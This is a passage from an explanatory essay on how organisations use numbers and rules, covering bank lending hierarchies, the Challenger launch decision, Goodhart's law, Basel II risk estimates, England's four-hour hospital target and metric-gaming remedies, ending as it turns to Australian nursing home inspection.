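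The loan officers expressed their opinions as scores, such as 5 out of 7 for the professionalism of a company's managers, but senior officials still gave them little weight. Turning a judgement into a score does not make it hard information, because someone at headquarters still doesn't know what a particular officer means by a 5.

Physical distance seems to explain much of the change. Second-level officials always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and they used the officer's opinion about as much as the officer did. Officials at the top two levels never worked there. Third-level officials decided 17 of their 54 cases in the loan officer's branch and 37 elsewhere. Those working elsewhere relied far more on the accounts. They also seemed to rely less on the officer's opinion, but 54 cases are too few to be sure of that. Opinions from loan officers with at least seven years at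 the bank kept more of their influence as they were passed on, although this result is weaker when officers are divided at the median of six years.

The companies approved at higher levels did not differ systematically in later profits or defaults. This is weak evidence either way, because Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001 and ruined good and bad borrowers alike. The files show that senior officials stopped using the experts' opinions, but they don't show that the bank lent badly as a result.

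A reorganisation of roughly 2,000 bank branches in India gives better evidence of the harm. *How organizational hierarchy affects information production* (2019) found that branches with more layers of hierarchy rationed credit, made loans that performed worse and used more standardised contracts. Where corruption was common, however, the more hierarchical branches did better. Head office can't tell whether a local officer favours a borrower because he knows the borrower is honest or because they are related.

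### When managers cannot see the results

Banks eventually find out whether a borrower repays, but many public agencies never get such a clear answer. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson thought this explained much of how those agencies behave. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he asked whether managers can observe what an agency's front-line staff do and what results from it.

| | Managers can observe the results | Managers cannot observe the results |
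|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe the work** | Production organisation, such as a tax collection agency | Procedural organisation, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers cannot observe the work** | Craft organisation, such as an army at war | Coping organisation, such as a school or a police patrol |

The army appears twice because what a general can observe changes between peacetime and war. In peacetime, he can watch soldiers drill and inspect their equipment but can't know whether any of it would win a war, so he relies on procedure. In combat, he can't watch what each unit is doing but can see which ones took the hill, so he is more willing to let them choose their methods. If Wilson is right, the same officers will apply rules rigidly in peacetime and grant discretion in war.

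Managers of coping organisations have the hardest job because they can't fully observe the work or isolate its effects. A head teacher can't sit in every classroom, and how a child eventually does depends on parents, friends and luck as well as teaching. Wilson expected these managers to concentrate on the parts of the work they can easily measure. Police managers, for example, might count traffic tickets, which may have little to do with whether the neighbourhood is safe.

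In *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016), an essay for Ribbonfarm, a blog on organisations, David Manheim added that the problem gets worse when nobody has said clearly what the organisation is for. A clear goal lets people notice when a measure no longer tracks it. With a vague goal, they have nothing to check the measure against, and they also want a way to justify their own work. Manheim gives the example of his own use of Twitter, where he had no particular aim. His posts linking to his work got more engagement when he added a picture of an interesting passage, but he later realised that people were enlarging the picture instead of opening the link. He wanted people to read the work, but because he hadn't made that an explicit goal, he nearly adopted a habit that led fewer people to read it.

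The anecdote about one person's Twitter account shows that the drift can happen without a bureaucracy or conflict between staff, though it can't establish how organisations behave. The goals of public agencies are also often vague for a good reason. Legislators who disagree about what schools are for can all vote for a law that promises "quality education" and leave the schools to settle the disagreement.

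Manheim took his partial remedy from Wilson, who argued that a strong sense of mission leads front-line staff to act as the agency's head would in their place. Manheim thought a strong enough mission might make measures unnecessary. This gives some support to Pournelle, because shared devotion to a goal would then protect an agency from crude numbers. But a shared mission helps only with colleagues, not with outsiders like the parent at the council meeting.

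### Decisions that outsiders will accept

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts usually adopt mechanical procedures because outsiders distrust them. He was disputing the common view that numbers spread into public life because they had worked so well in science. A profession that faces powerful critics needs to show that its answers don't depend on who did the sums, and Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Professions with secure standing can ask people to rely on their judgement, as British actuaries did in the 1850s when they told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace a skilled actuary's assessment of an insurance company.

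Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. The Flood Control Act of 1936 let the federal government take part in flood control projects whose benefits exceeded their costs, but did not specify how to count either. At first, the Corps's engineers could largely decide for themselves what a safer town or a new waterway was worth. But railways and electricity companies that stood to lose business to the projects attacked the calculations before Congress, as did rival agencies with dams of their own to build. The Corps responded by making its methods more uniform and detailed, and in 1950 an interagency committee issued a common manual. French state engineers had made similar calculations in the nineteenth century but kept far more discretion, which Porter attributed to their elite position and the trust that came with it.

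The Corps did standardise its methods to protect itself, as a reader of Pournelle might point out. But the pressure to do so came from opponents outside the organisation, and it would have fallen on whoever was in charge. Even an engineer who cared only about preventing floods would have needed the Corps to win those arguments in Congress.

In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, building on Porter, explained why better-designed numbers can't simply restore what is lost. A teacher's written comments on a student's essay may be detailed and perceptive, but they are hard to use for anyone who doesn't know the essay or the course. A letter grade is easy to combine with other grades, and employers and universities that have never met the teacher can use it. They can do so because the grade leaves out the context. Putting the context back would make the grade more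 informative but harder to use elsewhere, so an organisation that wants both has to give up some of each.

Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) adds that experts who must justify themselves to the public may give it a simplified version of their reasons and go on using the real ones. Or they may start to act only on reasons that non-experts can follow, which wastes much of their expertise. The director in the school example did this when she stopped making exceptions. Nguyen does not conclude that experts should be free from scrutiny, because scrutiny also exposes biased and corrupt experts.

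In the essay *Metrics, Cowardice, and Mistrust*, Ivan Vendrov makes a harsher version of the argument to explain why technology companies rely on crude figures, such as the number of daily users, even when this costs them money. An employee who judges whether a new feature is good for users may lose their job if they are wrong, while one who runs a trial and picks the version with the higher numbers is safe. Managers can't escape the risk by handing the decision to a colleague with better judgement, because they are blamed if they trust the wrong person. Each level of the company, up to the board, therefore asks the one below it for figures.

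Vendrov accepts that a crude measure can be the right choice. Police forces are often judged on the share of murders they solve, and murders are hard to hide or invent. A complicated index of police performance would probably be easier to manipulate. "Cowardice" is an unfair word for some of these cases. The director had good reason to expect that parents would see her exceptions as favours, and a few directors do hand out favours.

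Rules can protect officials from blame so thoroughly that nobody can be held responsible for a decision. The British writer Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), calls this an accountability sink, an arrangement in which the person you can complain to cannot change the decision, and the people who made the rule never hear about your case. One of his examples comes from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where in 1999 airline staff put 440 squirrels into an industrial shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions, and whoever wrote them had presumably not considered shipments of live animals like this one.

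Accountability sinks can be useful. A surgeon who follows an agreed protocol can operate on a very sick patient without risking their career if the patient dies, and might otherwise refuse the case. The same protection becomes harmful when the surgeon can see that the protocol doesn't fit the patient.

### The Challenger launch decision

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is an obvious test of Pournelle's law, because he counted many of NASA's engineers as devoted to its mission and much of its headquarters staff as devoted to the organisation itself. Engineers argued against launching the night before the shuttle lifted off on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from both sides of the launch dispute.

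The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against burning gas. On the afternoon of 27 January, the forecast was for the low 20s Fahrenheit overnight (about −6°C) and about 26°F at the planned launch time. This alarmed engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, because cold makes the rubber harder and slower to seal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly had inspected those boosters after the flight and found that gas had got past the first ring in two joints, leaving the grease "jet black".

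Thiokol's engineers made their case by telephone that evening to managers at the launch site in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters. Their vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns. "I couldn't quantify it. I had no data to quantify it," he testified, though he told them he knew that the cold was "away from goodness". He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back. Someone else said that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to rule out temperature as the cause. Boisjoly, who had looked at both leaks, replied that the one on the colder flight had been much worse.

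George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said a 53°F limit might mean waiting until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the sketches and photographs again and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch.

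Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night the company was trying to show that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission.

No honest engineer could have met that standard. Suppose the engineers had known that the chance of disaster was one in ten. Launching would have been reckless, but they could not have proved that the booster would fail, because it would probably have worked.

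NASA required the average temperature of the booster's propellant to be at least 40°F, but it had no official temperature limit for the joints. The propellant averaged about 55°F that night, so the shuttle met the requirement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, called it asinine to rely on this figure. The propellant was so massive and well insulated that hours of extreme cold would lower its average temperature by only a few degrees, while the thin rubber rings that sealed the joints near the surface froze.

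### What reached the top

At about five in the morning, Mulloy and his superior summarised an argument of more than two hours, with 14 charts, by telling the director of Marshall that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the matter had been resolved. They showed him a one-page fax in which Thiokol recommended the launch. Neither mentioned the concern to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, or Jesse Moore, the headquarters official at the top of the chain. Mulloy explained that the launch broke no criterion and needed no waiver, so the issue belonged at his own level.

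A second warning lost its force through wording alone. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might damage it. The president of its space division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought the launch unsafe. They instead told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a recommendation against launching, and the commission also found it ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident.

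The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely they thought a fatal failure was. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. For the main engines alone, engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, their managers 1 in 100,000, and engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought one or two in 100 was reasonable.

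In 1985, NASA set aside an alarming statistic in favour of judgement. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, about 1 in 25. NASA argued in a document that year that such figures did not apply to flights with a crew, for which it relied on "engineering judgment" instead of "numerical probability usage". A year later, the agency set aside an alarming judgement because there were no statistics to support it. Different officials were involved on the two occasions, but it is hard to believe that NASA would have applied either standard of proof if it had led to the opposite conclusion.

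Better statistics would have helped the engineers. All four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with only three of the warmer flights. The charts that night concentrated on the flights with damage, which made the one at 75°F look like a strong counterexample. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the statistician Edward Tufte has argued that showing the record of every flight could have led to a different decision. Boisjoly's judgement about temperature was soft information that somebody could have turned into hard information with a few more days.

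### Breaking the rules or following them

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer", against their engineers' views. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems among themselves. Both findings fit Pournelle's law fairly well, since these managers seem to have put their company's or centre's interests first.

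But the people at headquarters, whom Pournelle singled out, did not overrule anybody, because they never heard about the argument. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known, which may well be true, although he said it in hindsight. Lund's case is harder for the law to explain. He presented the recommendation against launching, and within about an hour he had joined in reversing it. A theory about which kind of person wins promotion can't explain why the same man gave both answers in one evening. Both his role and the question he was trying to answer had changed. Selection might still explain how somebody like Mason came to be in a position to change Lund's role.

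The American sociologist Diane Vaughan told Times Higher Education that she had chosen the case because she believed NASA had violated its safety rules to keep to its launch plans. After months with the hearing transcripts, she decided that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules" and that the commission had been mistaken. After O-ring damage in 1985, for example, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, but issuing a waiver was itself a NASA procedure, with its own paperwork.

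Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. Each time the O-rings showed damage, engineers and managers analysed it, found a reason to think the margin was still adequate, and flew again. The next time, similar damage was within their experience. In Feynman's example, hot gas had eaten a third of the way into one ring, and officials spoke of "a safety factor of three" because tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep. But the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge would not mean that the bridge was three times as strong as it needed to be.

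The engineers had taken part in this too. Boisjoly testified that tests of how the rings behaved in the first fraction of a second after ignition had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. Once the booster project stopped counting erosion as an anomaly, senior managers no longer received reports of it through the anomaly reporting system. Aldrich discovered this only after the accident, when he went back through the files.

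In Vaughan's account, even the demand for numbers was ordinary. NASA's engineers routinely challenged each other's data before a flight, and an argument based on how black the grease had looked was weak by the standards they all accepted. Lund and Boisjoly would disagree in part, since both testified that the burden of proof that night was the reverse of the usual one. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the habit of asking for data is sensible when somebody claims that a rocket is safe but dangerous when somebody fears that it isn't. Lund said he hadn't noticed that the burden had switched, and others who had followed the habit for years may not have noticed either.

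Pournelle's law seems to explain only part of the rule-following at NASA. His second group writes the rules, and some of NASA's may have served the bureaucracy at the expense of its missions, including the division of problems into levels that let Marshall keep bad news to itself. But the insistence on data came from engineering, and it exists largely to stop enthusiasts from launching on a hunch. The managers at Marshall and Thiokol look more like Merton's conscientious official than like Pournelle's faction, so replacing them would probably not have been enough.

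NASA did replace many of them, and it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage taken from orbit or the ground, but managers did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers once again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, without the photographs they needed as evidence. It also criticised how explanations and supporting detail were lost as analysis moved up the hierarchy. One slide prepared for managers had a reassuring title about the test data, but its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the pieces used in the tests.

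## What happens when a measure becomes a target

The education authority chose reading scores because everyone from the area manager to the council could use them. Once the authority starts replacing head teachers over those scores, teachers have a reason to change how they spend the school day. A more detailed metric would cover more of what good teaching involves and leave fewer gaps to exploit, but whether it works depends on how much time the extra detail takes and who supplies it.

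### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week for reading lessons. She spends *m* hours on letter sounds and spelling, which the test covers, and *u* hours discussing stories with the children, which it doesn't. Both are essential, since a child who can't make out the words never reaches the story, and a child who can only make out the words gets little from it. A simple formula with this property is

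value = √(*m* × *u*).

| Arrangement | Hours on *m* | Hours on paperwork | Hours on *u* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus for *m* | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bonus for *m*, with paperwork about *u* | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |

With no bonus, the teacher divides her time evenly. A bonus for test results leads her to spend more time on spelling, and the value of her teaching falls from 5 to 3. The authority then hears that children have stopped talking about books, so it requires a written log of every discussion, with evidence of what each child learned. She spends three hours a week on the log, all taken from spelling. She still spends only one hour on stories, because a well-written log earns as much credit as a good discussion. The authority now has more written information about her lessons, but the children learn less than they did under the bonus alone.

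I have simply stipulated these responses, and others are possible.

If the log did lead her to split the remaining seven hours evenly, the value would be 3.5, which is higher than with the bonus alone but lower than under the original arrangement. If the authority could measure the discussions accurately without taking any of her time, it could reward both tasks and restore the even split.

### When the best bonus is none

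Critics of paying teachers by test results argued that the money would draw effort away from curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this argument into a general model of pay. A worker chooses how much effort to put into *m* and *u*. The employer sees only *m* + *ε*, where *ε* is a random error with variance *σ*², and pays *β* + *α*(*m* + *ε*), where *β* is a fixed wage and *α* is the bonus rate. The worker picks the *m* and *u* that maximise *αm* − *C*(*m*, *u*), where *C* is the personal cost of the effort. Knowing this, the employer sets *α* to maximise

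*B*(*m*, *u*) − *C*(*m*, *u*) − ½*rα*²*σ*².

*B* is the value of the work. The last term is the cost of exposing the worker to an unpredictable income, which rises with the worker's dislike of risk, *r*. The best bonus rate is then

*α* = (*B*ₘ − *B*ᵤ*C*ₘᵤ/*C*ᵤᵤ) ÷ [1 + *rσ*²(*C*ₘₘ − *C*ₘᵤ²/*C*ᵤᵤ)].

*B*ₘ and *B*ᵤ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and *C*ₘᵤ/*C*ᵤᵤ is how much *u* the worker gives up for each extra unit of *m*. Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth 10 on spelling and 12 on stories. If a unit of spelling displaces half a unit of stories, the top line is 10 − 6 = 4, and a modest bonus makes sense. If it displaces nine-tenths of a unit, the top line is 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, and the employer should discourage spelling practice even though it is useful. When effort on one task makes the other easier, *C*ₘᵤ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus.

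Renovating a house is a more extreme case. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. If an hour of work is equally demanding whichever task it goes to, a builder offered any bonus for punctuality will spend every hour on finishing on time. The best contract therefore pays a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. A teacher who behaved like this builder would spend all ten hours on spelling, and her lessons would be worthless.

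Fixed pay works in the model because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it between tasks. They only have to be willing to follow instructions about which task matters, even if they aren't devoted to the mission. The employer can also give the tasks to different people, paying one teacher a bonus for spelling and another a salary for discussing stories.

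An employer can also restrict what else people do at work. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer should let a salesperson on commission conduct more personal business in office hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already directs the salesperson towards selling. An agency that can't measure good work can't reward it, so it has to rely more on forbidding distractions. This explains some of the rules that make bureaucracies irritating, without reference to who is in charge.

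Some facts about firms fit the model. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. Managers of company-owned McDonald's and Burger King restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profits, whereas franchisees running very similar restaurants kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Franchisees also own the restaurant's future profits, so they have a reason not to ruin its reputation to raise this month's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model to explain patterns that other researchers had already found, which supports it less than a successful prediction would.

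### Risk estimates at German banks

Banking regulators have tried more detailed metrics on a large scale. They require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Basel I, the international rules of 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories. An unsecured loan of €100 to a company needed €8 of capital regardless of how likely the company was to repay, so a bank could earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital.

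Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was close to what critics of crude numbers ask for. It let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and banks could then hold less capital against loans to safer companies. The models relied mainly on companies' accounts but could include judgements about, for example, the quality of a company's managers. Supervisors had to approve every model.

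*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) examined what the banks did with it. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones, and it reported default estimates for both. The researchers could therefore find companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one where the estimate determined the capital requirement and one where it did not. Both banks estimated the same company's default risk in the same year, but the estimate was a target only at the first bank.

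The banks' default estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. Across all loans under the new rules between 2008 and 2012, the banks predicted on average that 1.8% would default within a year, and 2.6% did. For loans still under the old rules, the same banks predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The working-paper version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

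The researchers calculated that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The errors were also largest where they saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in an already low estimate reduces the requirement far more than the same cut in a high one. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did. Banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same company.

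The underestimate was 0.8 to 1 percentage points larger for loans that banks made in the year after the reform than for those from the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have had less reason to include unfavourable soft information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. The estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the new rules began to apply to them, so the banks don't seem to have gone back and lowered them, which supervisors would probably have noticed.

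Banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. This counts against a more innocent explanation, that mistaken estimates accumulated unintentionally because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company is more likely to win its business. However, the researchers could reconstruct interest rates for only a small share of the loans, and supervisors couldn't see them at all. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They also do not judge whether the reform did more harm than good, since it led the large banks to lend more.

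The detailed metric still contained useful information, since the approved models were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't. But the capital requirement also depends on the level of each estimate, and the estimates were too low. In 2017, international regulators agreed to keep the detailed metric but add crude limits, setting a minimum for default estimates and restricting how far a bank's models could reduce its requirement below the standard one.

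### The four-hour target

England's health service used a much cruder measure. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the threshold to 95%. According to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, managers risked losing their jobs if their hospitals did badly. The same limit applied to a sprained ankle and a suspected stroke, and the figure did not measure the quality of treatment.

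As the pressure built up, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were using the service. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) asked how much of this improvement was real. They called the wider system of published ratings and threatened dismissals "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet production planning.

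Hospitals gamed the four-hour target in several ways. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the period when officials were measuring waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. To meet a separate limit on how long patients could wait for a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported doing so. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

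Bevan and Hood also sorted managers by how they respond to targets. "Saints" volunteer their own failures, and "honest triers" neither advertise failures nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but cheat when they have a reason and an opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject the goals and conceal what they are doing. People can move between these categories, unlike Pournelle's two groups. An honest trier who sees gamers get better ratings may start gaming too. Bevan and Hood thought this was happening in England, but nobody had audited the figures systematically, so they couldn't estimate how many managers belonged to each type or how much of the improvement was real.

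Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, later used better data, covering all 155 hospital trusts in England. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the harmful side effects that others had predicted. This suggests that Bevan and Hood's examples were not typical. The examples could still be true, because national statistics can miss a practice that few hospitals used or that left no trace in the data.

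Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target reduced the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital. Mortality fell by 14%. The researchers used the bunching of patients around the four-hour limit to estimate what would have happened without the target. Bevan and Hood had listed a similar peak in departures as a sign of gaming. A peak can appear because staff falsify the times, but also because they hurry to finish with patients who are close to the limit. The fall in mortality helps to distinguish between these explanations, because falsifying times would not prevent deaths and the target did not reward hospitals for preventing them.

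The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved those lives. In their working paper, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) compared patients of differing severity in more and less crowded hospitals. Mortality fell most where waits had fallen most, not where admissions had risen most. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they describe this comparison as strongly suggestive but not causal. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports a separate study of more than five million patients in England that also linked longer waits to deaths. It found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. That study is observational too, and sicker patients or worse hospitals could explain part of the association.

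### When a crude target helps

The formula for the teacher's ten hours shows one way a crude target can do good. If she had been spending one hour on spelling and nine on stories, the value would have been 3. A target that made her spend four hours on spelling would raise it to 4.9, but one that made her spend nine would bring it back to 3. English hospitals seem to have started from a similar position, with too little attention to waiting. Their target also had a stopping point, since a hospital gained nothing by getting a patient out in two hours rather than three and a half.

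It also helps if the measured task does not take too much time from the others. In an emergency department, diagnosing a patient sooner is often part of good care. At one major hospital's eye clinic, however, new and returning patients competed for the same appointments, and only new patients counted towards the waiting-time target. As the multitask model predicts, the hospital took time from the unmeasured task, cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments to meet the target. A parliamentary committee heard that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which was probably an underestimate.

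Dan Davies, who wrote about accountability sinks, thinks the popular version of Goodhart's law obscures the difference between good and bad targets. His newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general. A vaccination programme against smallpox can keep counting smallpox cases, because reducing that number is its goal. Trouble comes from indirect measures, which stand in for the result because they used to move with it. On this view, people who complain about "teaching to the test" are objecting to a test that measures the wrong thing.

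Davies's distinction explains some of the contrast between the hospitals and the banks. A long wait is itself bad for a patient, whereas an estimated probability of default is only a forecast, and German banks saved money by lowering it. But the distinction doesn't remove the problem of false reporting. A reader replied to Davies that people can count only the smallpox cases that someone has detected and reported, and an official can reduce that number by testing less. The gap between hospitals' records and patients' memories suggests that even a direct measure can be inaccurate when the organisation under pressure does the measuring.

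Davies thinks it is best to agree on the results and the budget, then let the people doing the work decide how to produce those results. A manager who needs a dashboard of indirect measures usually has a different problem, a lack of trust in the staff. Until that trust exists, Davies recommends using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than punish. The education authority could follow the last part of this advice immediately by sending an inspector to any school that averages below 60 before deciding anything about its head teacher. The rest is harder in education, where another reader doubted that anyone could test for all the results schools are supposed to produce.

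### Measures that are harder to game

In *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, published on Ribbonfarm, David Manheim argued that a metric reduces many dimensions to one and ignores cause and effect. In his example, grades in a university's first statistics course predict grades in the second well, because both depend on how much the student has learned. Marking the first course more generously would raise its grades without teaching anyone more statistics. People who treat a score as the thing it was supposed to indicate can make the same mistake, raising the score without improving what it measures. For example, a teacher under pressure to raise mathematics scores can show pupils how to try each multiple-choice answer in the equation until one fits. The pupils will score better without being able to solve the equation.

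*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses several ways to make measures harder to game, all of which have drawbacks. The simplest is to use more measures. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, adding even a rough measure of time spent on art gives the school a reason to keep art lessons. But each new measure may have its own loophole. Testing more subjects also takes up more lesson time, and it doesn't reduce cheating if pupils can cheat on all the tests.

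An authority could also keep the measure secret, as examiners do with their questions. Teachers who know that the goal is good reading, but don't know how the authority will check, can do little except teach reading. Secrecy works best when the authority uses a measure once and then changes it, because people work out what it rewards after a few rounds. The authority could also choose the measure, or the weight on each part of it, after the year has ended. This has a similar effect, but it delays feedback and lets whoever chooses favour a friend. To limit favouritism, an outsider could choose from a list published in advance. Random weights reduce the benefit of gaming without relying on anyone's honesty, but they weaken the link between good work and reward.

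All three remedies would make it harder for the director to answer a parent at the council meeting. She would have to explain that a school lost its head teacher because of a measure that the authority had kept secret, chosen afterwards or drawn by lot. Manheim acknowledges that each remedy can seem unfair, and adds that public authorities face a higher burden of fairness than private businesses do. A measure that outsiders can check is also one that teachers can study in advance, so protecting it from gaming tends to make it harder for outsiders to check.

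Human judgement can also fill some of the gaps, for example when programmers rate each other's work and mark down code written quickly and badly. But collecting ratings takes time, and people may try to please their raters or undermine their rivals. Rewarding people for reaching a set level, instead of for getting the highest possible figure, removes some of the pressure. However, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) warns that a limit can become a target. For example, once regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines had a reason to schedule crews right up to the cap.

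Even a good measure can end up being used for a different purpose. Manheim's example is the phonics check that English schools give to pupils in their first year of formal lessons. Researchers found it useful for identifying children who might struggle to read, but it soon became a way to judge teachers and schools. That gave teachers a new reason to drill children for the check, even if the check itself hadn't changed. Manheim's last suggestion is to measure nothing if the incentives would do more harm than good.

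### Why people keep measures they know are bad

Lithuania has spent years trying to fix a measure that its researchers learned to exploit. *Insular policy feedback*, a Leiden Madtrics blog post in which researchers summarize their own study of policy documents, publication data and 57 interviews, describes how the country funded research between 2005 and 2022. From the mid-2000s, the government rewarded universities for publishing in journals indexed in international databases such as Web of Science, which it took as a sign of quality. From 2009, Web of Science admitted a number of Lithuanian universities' own journals, so universities could report more "international" publications without sending their work abroad.

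Policymakers responded with stricter numerical thresholds and eventually a list of suspended journals whose articles no longer counted. Universities began paying researchers for articles in highly ranked foreign journals, and researchers moved to whichever journals still earned credit. Each correction made the metric more complicated and gave people something new to adapt to.

The study offers two reasons why the system survived. The first is close to Pournelle's claim about who writes the rules. Lithuania has a small research community, and the same senior scholars often conducted research, ran institutions, evaluated others and advised on policy. They could shape the criteria to suit themselves and adjust quickly when the criteria changed. However, they were scientists, and Pournelle would be more likely to place them among the staff devoted to an organisation's goals. They could prefer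 rules that favoured their own departments without caring more about the ministry than about science.

The other reason is that almost any government that gives money to one university and refuses it to another has to justify the decision, and a publication count looks fair and is easy to defend. Replacing the count with expert judgement would mean trusting experts in a country where most of them have a stake in the result. The study therefore argues that better metrics won't be enough unless reformers also change who sets the criteria and how they justify their decisions.

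They expect larger countries to have some protection, because the people who make the rules are further from those who live under them. One country's experience can't establish that, but England's suggests that distance alone is not enough. English hospitals did not set their own waiting-time targets, but they supplied much of the data the government used to judge them. The government had also promised shorter waits, and Bevan and Hood noted that a suspicious observer might see the lack of a systematic audit as a deliberate choice not to check the data.

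## When officials' discretion beats rules, and when it does worse

A defender of the rule about head teachers might argue that inspectors could never replace it, because if 20 inspectors applied a standard as vague as "every child should learn to read with understanding", a school's result would depend on which inspector visited. Two Australian researchers expected similar inconsistency among nursing home inspectors, but changed their minds after measuring how often the inspectors agreed.

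### Thirty-one broad standards

In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia's federal government took over the inspection of nursing homes from the states. It negotiated 31 standards with state governments, the industry, unions, professional bodies and consumer groups. The standards included a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity, and critics dismissed them as motherhood statements. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit in *The Politics of Legalism* that they agreed with the critics at first and were embarrassed when they discussed the standards with American regulators.

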